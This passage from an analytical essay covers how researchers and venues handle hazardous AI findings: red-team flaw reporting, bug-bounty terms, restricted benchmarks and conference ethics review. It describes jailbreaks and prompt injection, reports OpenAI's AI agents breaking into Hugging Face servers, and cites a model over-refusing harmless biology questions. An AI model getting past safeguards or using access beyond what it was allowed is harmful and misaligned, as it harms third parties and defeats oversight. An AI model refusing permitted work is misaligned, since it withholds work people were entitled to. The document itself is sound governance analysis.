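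Similar surveys are appearing again. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already makes the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or will within two to three years. The earlier mistake is a reason to treat this figure cautiously, but AI has changed what unskilled people can do, and the earlier forecasters had no comparable change to point to.

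AI companies could fill one of the gaps in the evidence with fairly little effort. When they investigate someone who seems to want to cause harm, they could record whether the person had pasted in a published paper, cited a warning or asked about something in the news. Even a yearly count without names or technical details would be better evidence about attention hazards than a single message from 1999.

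## How do AI red-teamers report what they find?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but released only the smallest version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and gave several groups of university researchers early access to study the risks.

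OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two young computer scientists published their own version and estimated that anyone could repeat their work for about $50,000.

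Critics concluded that the delay had done little except alarm the public and keep the model from academics who couldn't afford to build a copy. OpenAI thought it had gained useful time to study the risks. The quick replication supports the critics, since it shows secrecy could not have lasted long. The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle the argument, because convincing machine-written text is hard to recognise and the model might not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

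In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a hosted service, partly so it could cut off people who misused the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, suggests trying a model through a hosted service before releasing its weights.

### Why a flaw in a model is hard to repair

Red-teamers test a system by trying, with permission or in good faith, to make it fail or cause harm. They usually have to decide what to do about a particular flaw, whereas the GPT-2 dispute was about whether to release a whole model. In the umbrella example, the flaw might be that an AI agent agrees to file false claims.

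A patch can often remove a software flaw completely, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, so nobody can remove one harmful behaviour in the same way. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or add a filter that blocks suspicious ones, but a differently worded request may still get through.

The same flaw may affect rival models. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put questions about hazardous biology to 52 models from ten developers. One theme accounted for over 40% of the questions that even the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. If only one developer fixes such a weakness, a malicious user can switch to another model. The researchers published the finding but did not name the theme.

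Developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and repairs to hosted models may not last either. Marshall and colleagues tested four hosted models twice, a few weeks apart. One refused 28 percentage points more of the hazardous questions the second time, but two others refused 12 and 15 points fewer. A flaw may therefore return within weeks of a researcher confirming that the developer has fixed it.

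These differences weaken the case for a fixed disclosure deadline like those software researchers use, because pressuring the developer achieves less if no complete repair exists. The exposure model above gives a rough estimate of how effective a partial repair must be. Suppose the researcher warns the developer privately and publishes three months later, when the repair is ready. If attackers would rediscover the flaw once every five years on average, publishing leaves less exposure than silence only if the repair removes more than about 61% of the exposure. If they would rediscover it every six months, removing about 7% is enough.

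Publishing is therefore easier to justify for a flaw that many users will come across by accident than for an obscure one in a model that people have downloaded. The researcher can still tell the developer about the obscure flaw privately, so that the next model doesn't have it. A deadline could also require the developer to explain what it has done to reduce the risk, even if it can't promise a complete fix.

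### A proposal for reporting flaws

In March 2025, more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a process for outsiders to report flaws in AI models. Much of the process, described in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, comes from software security. Testers would submit a standard report that identifies the affected system and version, explains how to reproduce the problem and describes who could be harmed. They would also follow rules of engagement, which limit what they may do.

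In return, developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Developers' terms of use often forbid getting around safeguards, so without this promise a tester may be sued or lose access to the model. The US AI Safety Institute's draft, published two months earlier, also recommends a safe harbour that protects testers from both legal action and account restrictions. It suggests paying for reports and giving vetted researchers versions of models with fewer safeguards.

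The wording of the safe harbour affects who controls publication. In the draft, testers have to follow the developer's disclosure policy to qualify. If that policy lets them publish only with the developer's permission, the developer can use the safe harbour to silence them. The developer also can't promise that a prosecutor or another company won't take action against the tester.

Longpre and colleagues also wanted a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. This would help with weaknesses like the one Marshall and colleagues found, since a researcher may not have contacts at ten developers. The large developers already share some vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but smaller companies and people who adapt downloaded models are outside that agreement. Including them would warn more of the people who need it, but would also increase the chance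 of a leak.

### What AI companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that make AI products, taken from lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They found no channel for reporting any kind of flaw at 96 (36%) of them. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The earliest mention was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its reward scheme.

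The policies that did mention AI were more likely to accept some kinds of flaw than others.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction: copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the model reads | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking: getting a model to ignore its safeguards | 3 | 8 |
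| Hallucination: stating false information as fact | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. They were much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks and harmful output. These matter most for many threat pathways because the victim is often neither the company nor its customer. Software vendors that are slow to fix flaws pose a similar problem, since they bear only part of the losses their delay causes.

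The most common reason for excluding a flaw, given by eight companies, was that it had no demonstrable effect on security. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five that the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and four that the risk was low. Two said they couldn't patch it. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". Whether a flaw affects other users is a sensible test for ordinary security, where the worry is that one user will attack another, but it makes less sense if the user wants help to defraud someone who has never used the model.

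The survey may understate how receptive companies are. A company can accept reports of AI flaws under a general policy that never mentions them, as the programming-tool maker Cursor has done. Some companies may also handle these flaws through private schemes. But a researcher who finds a flaw has to rely on the published terms when deciding whether to report it. Only 18% of the policies that didn't mention AI included a safe harbour, compared with 67% of those that did.

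The largest developers had quite different terms in 2025.

| Developer | Treatment of reports about AI models in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Invited reports on model safety, and ran a reward scheme for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request |
| Google | Had a separate channel for ways that people could abuse its products, but excluded jailbreaks |
| Microsoft | Rated the severity of AI flaws on a separate scale |
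| Meta | Accepted AI flaws, but not problems that testers could not reproduce consistently |
| OpenAI | Excluded problems with the model's behaviour from its main reward scheme, but let people report them elsewhere without payment |

OpenAI argued that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Even so, in 2025 it ran separate contests in which vetted testers could win $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. Entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. The agreement keeps a working jailbreak away from attackers, but the public must rely on OpenAI to learn what the testers found.

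These terms change often, so a researcher should check them before starting a test. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes between 2018 and August 2025 in what 46 companies' policies said about AI.

### Publishing test results without publishing the test

Some researchers measure a dangerous ability across many models. They usually want to publish the scores, so that developers and governments can act on them, but the questions and the models' answers may be hazardous. Researchers have handled this problem in different ways in four tests of hazardous knowledge.

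| Test | What it measures | What anyone can see | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (2024) | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | All 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Sensitive questions, removed before release |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | Ability to solve practical problems in virology | Scores and a general description | Most of the 322 questions |
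| BioTIER (2026) | Whether models refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones | Scores for each model, themes and some examples | The full data, available on request to organisations with a record in AI safety research |
| BioDisclose (2026) | How much hazardous detail models reveal | Scores, scoring rules and redacted prompts | Full prompts for high-risk subjects, and the most dangerous answers |

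WMDP uses proxies, which are less dangerous questions that stand in for the knowledge an attacker would need. The US AI Safety Institute's draft says a proxy should be at least as easy as the harmful task it represents, so that a model that fails the proxy would probably fail the harmful task too. Passing the proxy is weaker evidence that the model could do the harmful task, especially if the test is multiple choice.

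Anyone can check whether the questions in a public test are sensible, but developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score might then show only that the model has seen the answers. Restricting access to the questions reduces this problem and keeps hazardous material private, but outsiders then have to trust the people who wrote them. As noted earlier, expert virologists scored 22% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own field. Few people can examine those questions to see whether the experts scored low because laboratory work is difficult or because the questions are badly written.

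BioTIER includes 398 questions that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. Without the second set, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous questions, the highest share of any model, but also refused nearly a quarter of the ones it should have answered. Most of those were on subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as general questions about biosafety. Biologists may disagree with how BioTIER classifies these questions, but most biologists can't see the full list.

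Publishing scores for named models also creates an attention hazard, because attackers can see which models refuse least. The extra risk is probably small. The most permissive model answered 95% of the hazardous questions, and an attacker who also tried the other 51 would get answers to only about 2% more. Many attackers could also find a permissive model by trial and error. Publishing the scores has the benefit of putting public pressure on developers whose models refuse little. Anonymising the weak theme is easier to justify than anonymising the models, because naming the theme would direct attackers to a subject that almost no developer has protected.

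In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) decide how to release each answer according to how much it reveals. They sort answers into four levels: refusals, general concepts, technical details and complete procedures. They can usually share the first two after a routine check, may redact technical details, and withhold complete procedures from public release. Researchers who want restricted material may have to state their purpose and affiliation and explain how they will protect the data, and may receive only the part they need.

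The scale also reveals a difference that a single refusal rate would have hidden. The five models gave technical details or more in 9% to 64% of their answers, but a complete procedure in fewer than 6%. The scores don't measure whether the information was correct or would work in a laboratory, which only a much riskier test could establish.

For the most sensitive subjects, evaluators may share details only with a government. The US AI Safety Institute allows for this in its draft, and notes that government agencies can study some risks in classified settings. Officials may also be the only people with enough secret knowledge to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is right. But if only officials see the results, the public can't tell whether they asked the developer to fix anything.

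### When the law forbids publication

Nuclear weapons are also the subject on which US law most clearly limits what a researcher can publish. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret unless the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. A red-teamer who gets a model to produce an accurate design may therefore break the law by publishing it, even if the purpose is to prove that the model is dangerous.

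The government used this law against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. A judge temporarily barred it from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The law delayed the article but could not stop other people from working out similar information, and the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published it.

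Export controls can also restrict technical information about weapons. The Dutch government, for example, required Fouchier to get a licence for the H5N1 paper. These laws mostly concern specific technical content, so they wouldn't normally stop a researcher from reporting that a model had failed a test, though a contract might.

### Contracts and redaction

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises testers for concentrating too much on models and neglecting the organisations and systems around them. Outsiders can test a public model without permission, but they need the developer's permission to examine its internal systems, and that permission comes with conditions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists non-disclosure agreements among the usual legal safeguards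 and notes that evaluators often get little information and only days to work. Two organisations, including the UK government's AI institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

In 2026, developers began to give evaluators much deeper access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to work inside Anthropic for three weeks. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating an incident there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and ask for limited redactions, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text.

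Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a company be allowed to redact material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. It matters who decides what is commercially sensitive, since evidence that a company's safety systems work badly could easily hurt its business. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Readers would then know when something important was missing, even if they couldn't see what it was.

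Developers might be more willing to take part if the contract had an exit clause that let them block publication of any findings. The evaluator could still announce the purpose and dates of the assessment. If most assessments led to a report, an announcement without one would suggest that the assessment had gone badly. But readers could infer very little from it if exit clauses became common, and some might wrongly conclude that the company had passed.

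Giving companies less control has some precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR private information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. But evaluators may still soften their criticism without being asked, because they depend on developers for access and may want to work for them later. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore want evaluators to declare conflicts of interest, and suggest a waiting period before they can join a company they have assessed.

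### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed that sharing information with evaluators can also be risky for a company's own staff. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

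The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents into the servers of the company Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

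OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, particularly secrets that could help an attacker. But if staff don't know what they may tell an evaluator, they may say too little, and the evaluator may miss problems. The safe harbours described above protect outside testers, not employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want companies and evaluators to agree on access and how to handle information before an assessment begins. The agreement could also list what employees may share without asking and name someone who can quickly approve the rest.

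## How do AI safety venues review work that could help attackers?

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so conference reviewers have much of the influence that journal editors have in biology. A reviewer who thinks a paper could help attackers can often ask an ethics reviewer to look at it. Ethics reviewers usually advise but cannot reject the paper or remove anything from it. Most conferences let authors post a preprint, so the paper may have been online for weeks by the time an ethics reviewer reads it.

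### What authors have to write

The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, ask authors to address ethics in different ways. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist that covers ethics and effects on society, but doesn't require a separate section on broader impacts. ICML asks authors to discuss risks directly associated with their work (*Research Ethics*), and doesn't count the impact statement toward the page limit. ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI, but only recommends an ethics statement.

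AAAI, a large general AI conference, counts an optional ethics statement towards the seven pages allowed for content in its 2027 rules, so authors who write one have less room for their results. AIES, the related conference on AI ethics, also makes these statements optional but gives authors an extra page for them (*9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2026).

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, asks for much more. For 2026, it required every paper to include an ethics appendix and could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

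| Conference | What authors must state | Who checks it | Must they tell affected parties first? | Can reviewers demand redaction? | What can lead to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Answers to a checklist | Reviewers, then ethics reviewers if someone flags the paper | They should follow the system owner's procedure | Ethics reviewers can recommend changes | A serious breach of the code of ethics |
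| ICML 2026 | Risks directly associated with the work | Reviewers, then an ethics review if someone flags the paper | Not in its ethics guidelines | Not in its ethics guidelines | Not in its ethics guidelines |
| ICLR 2027 | That they accept the code of ethics | Reviewers and area chairs | They should tell "appropriate parties", but no date is set | Not in its author guidelines | A breach of the code, at any point |
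| AAAI 2027 | Nothing on ethics | Reviewers | Not in its submission instructions | Not in its submission instructions | A breach of AAAI's ethics or conduct rules |
| AIES 2026 | Nothing on ethics | Reviewers | Not in its call for papers | Not in its call for papers | No ethical grounds in its call for papers |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Possible harms, and why they decided to publish | All reviewers, and an ethics committee for flagged papers | Yes, unless they justify a delay | In effect, because acceptance can depend on changes | A poor ethics appendix or an unjustified delay in disclosure |

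ICML does not expect authors to fully address risks from speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This is reasonable for a paper on faster training, since nobody can list everything people might do with a better model. It is less reasonable for a paper on bypassing models' safeguards, because the misuse is easy to foresee even if the authors can't say who would attempt it.

ICML also gives reviewers six categories for flagging a paper, but none is specifically for work that would help an attacker. The example for the privacy and security category is about personal data. A reviewer worried about a threat pathway would probably have to choose "inappropriate potential applications", where the example is about weapons.

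NeurIPS comes closer to addressing the problem. It rejects research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, the second rule would exclude a lot of security research, since a published attack can help someone commit a crime. But NeurIPS also tells authors how to disclose vulnerabilities, so it evidently expects to publish some papers about them.

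Some conferences invite papers on attacks. *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, IEEE SaTML's notice for its 2026 meeting, lists novel attacks on machine learning first among its topics. Reviewers at such a conference can't treat an attack as a warning sign in itself, so they have to judge whether the paper contains more detail than defenders need.

### One flagged paper at NeurIPS

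Suppose a researcher submits a paper on the umbrella fraud to NeurIPS and attaches the AI agent's code.

NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The railway may not have one, and many AI companies don't. If the railway has a procedure that forbids publication without consent, following it would let the railway block the paper.

At NeurIPS, the main reviewers consider the code of ethics as well as the science. If a reviewer is worried about a paper, the reviewer or the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, can flag it for ethics review. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, which is sensible because attackers could use the labels to decide which papers to read.

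The paper then goes to an ethics reviewer. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to review up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. The ethics reviewer might advise the researcher to warn the railway and remove the agent's code. The researcher and the main reviewers can read this advice but don't learn who wrote it. The researcher can reply, but can't submit a revised paper at this stage. In 2024, NeurIPS also asked ethics reviewers to join any follow-up discussion with the authors.

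The main reviewers and area chair consider the advice when they decide whether to recommend the paper. In extreme cases, the programme chairs, who oversee paper selection, can reject it on ethical grounds however good the science is. NeurIPS says such rejections are rare but doesn't give a number. It says that in past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

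If NeurIPS accepts the umbrella paper, it expects the researcher to address the reviews in the final version. It publishes the main reviews of accepted papers, but the authors decide whether to publish the ethics review. Readers may not learn that anyone raised a concern, or whether the researcher followed the advice. NeurIPS can still investigate after publication and revoke the paper's status, but it can't recall copies that people already have.

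This procedure depends heavily on the first step, because ethics reviewers mostly see papers that someone has flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazardous paper has three reviewers and each has a 30% chance of noticing the danger. All three will miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of machine learning may know little about fraud or virology, so the chance could be lower than 30% on some subjects.

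FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has a similar procedure but involves the programme chairs earlier. Reviewers tick a box to flag a concern, and the chairs then study the paper to confirm it. The chairs can add reviewers with expertise in that area (FAccT, 2026). For a paper that describes a threat pathway, this could mean finding someone who understands the attack as well as research ethics.

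### How security conferences differ

Security conferences have had longer than AI safety venues to work out their rules. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, draws on 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviews with 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call in 2013, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy did so in its 2017 call.

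In 2021, the IEEE conference accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel without its maintainers' consent. This caused a public controversy, and both conferences set up research ethics committees the following year. They work much like ethics review at NeurIPS. One or two members examine a flagged paper and question its authors, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

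The harm in the Linux case came from the experiment, not from what readers could learn from the paper. Ethics rules often concern harm caused by the research itself, such as harm to volunteers, people whose data appear in a study or users of a live system. A researcher can work out a threat pathway on paper without causing any such harm, so reviewers who consider only how the work was done could approve a very dangerous document.

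USENIX asks authors to justify publishing their research separately from doing it. They have to consider everyone publication might affect, now or in the future, and describe any harms they couldn't prevent. USENIX also tells them that not publishing finished work is sometimes the most ethical choice, and warns them not to pick the decision they want and then look for an argument to support it.

USENIX expects authors to report a vulnerability as soon as they find it, because an attacker may discover it independently. If they haven't reported it before submitting the paper, they have to show that the delay is better for users or the public. They also have to say whom they told and what happened. For a flaw that affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinator, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA. This advice would be more useful than the NeurIPS rule to a researcher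 who had found a weakness in four hundred railways. However, an agency used to software flaws might not know whom to tell about a voucher fraud.

Some of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted flexible disclosure rules. They mentioned vendors that had broken embargoes and hardware companies that need a long time to change their products.

USENIX can also delay publication. It put papers from its first round of 2026 online after authors submitted final versions in January, but authors could ask for an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August. An embargo gave defenders around six extra months, but it ended on that date whether or not anyone had fixed the flaw.

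### The pressure to share everything

Conferences also want published results to be reproducible, which encourages authors to reveal more. NeurIPS asks all authors to provide enough information to reproduce their results. AAAI goes further by telling reviewers to ignore promises to release code or data after acceptance, and to assume that anything missing from the submission will never be released. An author who withholds a working attack may therefore get a lower score for reproducibility. The biology editors who met in 2003 left each journal to resolve the same conflict.

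USENIX normally wants authors to provide code and data when they submit a paper and to keep them public after acceptance. But it explicitly lets them withhold material that attackers could use before defences are in place, as long as they explain why. AAAI's reproducibility guidelines have no such exception, and adding one like USENIX's would be an easy improvement.

Authors could instead show the hazardous material only to reviewers. NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential and forbids them from sharing papers or code with AI models it hasn't approved. However, review is double-blind, so authors don't know who their reviewers are. Conferences check reviewers for expertise and conflicts of interest, which is less vetting than managed access requires.

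At ICLR, files uploaded with a paper become public along with it, so an author who overlooks this could publish a working attack by accident. ICLR says authors can keep code private by posting a link in a comment that only the reviewers and area chairs can see.

### How far conferences have followed the 2021 recommendations

In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published recommendations on responsible publication. It asked researchers to report more about their work and its possible harms. It asked leaders of research organisations to consider those harms earlier and to commend staff who identified them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider possible harms during peer review and to set up a separate process for assessing risky papers.

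Conferences have adopted the last of these ideas most visibly. NeurIPS and ICML have a separate ethics review, and three of the four leading security conferences have ethics committees. The fourth, ACM CCS, assigns ethics review to the chairs of its subject tracks. AAAI's description of its two-phase review for 2027 mentions no separate ethics stage (AAAI, 2026).

Venues less often praise authors for identifying harms, but NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about the possible negative effects of their work. An author who expects a penalty for disclosing a danger has a reason to leave it out of the checklist, which makes reviewers less likely to notice it.

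Venues have made the least progress on reviewing research before it is finished. USENIX tells authors to consider ethics as early as possible, but conference reviewers see only finished work. Three of the junior researchers in the interviews wanted to consult an ethics committee before starting a project, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the time. Two recalled a service that had answered authors' questions about ethics. It closed because few people used it, and because the authors who most needed advice might not have thought about ethics beforehand.

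These similarities don't show that the Partnership on AI caused the changes. NeurIPS had already asked for broader impact statements in 2020, and the security conferences were reacting largely to their own controversies.

### Do written statements change what people publish?

USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of papers in that year's first round of submissions were rejected, mainly because they had no ethics section. That rate is almost no evidence of how the venue handles hazardous work, because going on to review depended on having the section, however dangerous the paper was.

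More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them think about their research. One said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference. But junior researchers described copying the wording of other papers or getting an AI model to write the section. One programme chair said most people they had spoken to hated the requirement, mainly because of the automatic rejections.

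According to another interviewee, the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. This is the best argument for making everyone write a statement, since an optional one will mostly attract authors who have already thought about the issue. It is also a reason to expect little from the statements, because an author who hasn't recognised a danger will probably write that there isn't one, and a reviewer then has to notice the mistake.

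The interviews can't establish whether authors removed anything from their papers, because participants were describing their own behaviour and were probably more interested in ethics than most. Hantke and colleagues also counted ethics-related terms in published papers. These terms were largely absent in the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences and 28.3% of those at USENIX Security. The count stops at 2024 because the new rule would have raised the USENIX figure even if authors' views hadn't changed. The count shows that authors discuss ethics more, but it doesn't show whether they changed what they publish.

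ICLR would be a good place to run a better test because it keeps submitted versions, revisions and reviews online. Someone could find papers in which a reviewer raised a security concern and check whether the authors then removed any details. The same study would be much harder at NeurIPS, where rejected papers and ethics reviews become public only if the authors agree.

Readers would learn little about threat pathways from a published total of ethics flags that combined copyright, consent, bias and dangerous information. Conferences could separately report how many papers reviewers flagged because a reader could use them to cause harm, and how many of those papers changed before publication.

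### The preprint usually comes first

Most of these safeguards come too late if the paper is already public. NeurIPS, ICLR, AAAI, AIES and USENIX all allow preprints. Authors who submitted a paper to ICLR on the 16 September 2026 deadline could post it online the same day. The reviews came out 43 days later, on 29 October, and decisions were due on 9 December. By comparison, someone turned the public Dirty Frag patch into an exploit within two days.

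arXiv is the main preprint server for AI. Its moderators check that a submission is scholarly and on a suitable subject, but they don't review it as a conference would. The biology servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, by contrast, screen submissions for dangerous material.

ICLR's rules can leave hazardous papers permanently public. Authors can delete a submission before the deadline, but a paper withdrawn afterwards stays on a public website with their names on it. The withdrawal policy makes no exception for authors who realise after the deadline that their paper is hazardous. Rejected papers stay online too, so although the ICLR code of ethics lets the conference reject harmful work at any point, a paper rejected as dangerous would normally remain available to attackers. A simple remedy would be to let the programme chairs hide such papers while keeping a record that they existed.

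Conferences have good reasons to allow preprints. NeurIPS wants authors to be able to prove when they did the work and to share it quickly. A ban would make other researchers in a fast-moving field wait months for harmless results. But researchers with a hazardous paper can often get the same credit without revealing everything. They can post a preprint without the dangerous details, along with a hash commitment to the full version, and add the details later if reviewers agree that doing so is safe.

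Authors can also ignore a rejection and publish elsewhere. One of the security researchers interviewed had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Two other interviewees weren't worried, because a paper in a minor venue has little impact and does little for its author's career. That may discourage academics who want prestige, but it doesn't protect the public, since a criminal can use an attack method from an obscure website as easily as one from a famous conference.

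Security conferences have sometimes accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page. One interviewee pointed out that the preprint usually circulates without the statement. Similarly, if a conference removed a section that was still in the preprint, people could read it there.

### Forums and company blogs

AI safety researchers also publish on internet forums. Established members of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum can post without an editor's approval, so any moderation of a hazardous post usually happens after people have begun reading it. The Alignment Forum, which specialises in technical work on making AI systems safe, lets only approved members post directly, but they don't have to send each post to a reviewer first.

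Commenters on a post can correct a mistaken threat pathway within hours, much faster than a journal could. But a well-meaning commenter may also make the post more useful to attackers by supplying a missing step. An author who is unsure about a post could first send a private draft to two or three people who know the subject and ask what an attacker would learn from it.

Companies and research institutes decide for themselves what to publish on their blogs. They can review a document before anyone outside sees it, which conferences can't do. They can also release only a warning, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses. But a company may hold back findings because they would embarrass it.

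### Secrecy rules inside research organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, adopted one of the strictest policies. In 2018, it announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was mainly worried that its ideas could help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it, which is a different danger from showing criminals how to carry out an attack. It also hoped its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

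In 2020, MIRI said that the research programme it had been pursuing had largely failed. Nobody can tell whether secrecy contributed, since the work might have failed anyway. But outside researchers had little chance to find mistakes in it or learn from what went wrong, and donors had to judge the organisation without seeing most of its results.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its own policy in 2022, which divided information into three groups: secret, for named individuals; private, for a defined group such as the company's staff; and public. Like MIRI, Conjecture was mostly concerned about speeding up the development of powerful AI. The same levels would also work for threat pathways, because someone has to decide who needs each piece of information. Researchers could then tell a colleague who could fix a problem without telling strangers who could exploit it, which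 a blanket rule of silence would prevent.

Organisations that test AI models today tend to restrict specific material, such as hazardous test questions or results meant only for a government, rather than whole projects. This keeps more of the research open to criticism than MIRI's policy did.

It also depends on having colleagues, contracts and official contacts. A student who works out a threat pathway alone may have none of these. The first person to assess the danger may then be a conference reviewer who sees the paper after it is online.

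## Who should decide what is left out, and by what procedure?

A researcher who works out a threat pathway can often decide alone whether to publish it. This is riskier when several people have made the same discovery, because only one of them has to publish for it to become public. Suppose ten researchers find something that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

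Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when all ten researchers want what is best for everyone and are as likely to overestimate a danger as to underestimate it, because the most optimistic of them effectively decides for the whole group.

### Deciding together

Researchers could decide as a group what to leave out. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

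Researchers will find it harder to discuss whether to publish if they don't know about one another, or if describing the finding would spread the hazard. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a researcher in this position imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if most would agree. Alternatively, each researcher could require a larger margin of safety when more people might have made the same discovery.

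A real majority vote works extremely well if people make their mistakes independently, but much less well if they share a false belief, for example because they all read the same mistaken report that criminals already know the method. In the table below, each of the ten researchers still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and only the source of the mistakes changes.

| Source of the mistakes | At least one researcher publishes, if each decides alone | Six or more vote to publish |
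|---|---|---|
| All independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half from a shared false belief | 45% | 5% |
| All from a shared false belief | 10% | 10% |

Voting still helps in the middle row, but it fails over 300 times as often as in the first. Researchers who trained together, read the same papers and work for the same employer probably make many of the same mistakes, so a panel may gain more from one member with a different background than from several more colleagues.

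It also matters who votes. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, although many people now admire him for it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, such as the people a decision affects. A similar problem arises if a company's staff vote on whether to publish something that would embarrass the company.

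### When the most cautious reviewer decides

Groups can also withhold findings they should publish. Suppose a finding would do more good than harm, but any of ten reviewers can block it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that someone blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the same unilateralist's curse, in which one person can prevent an action rather than take it.

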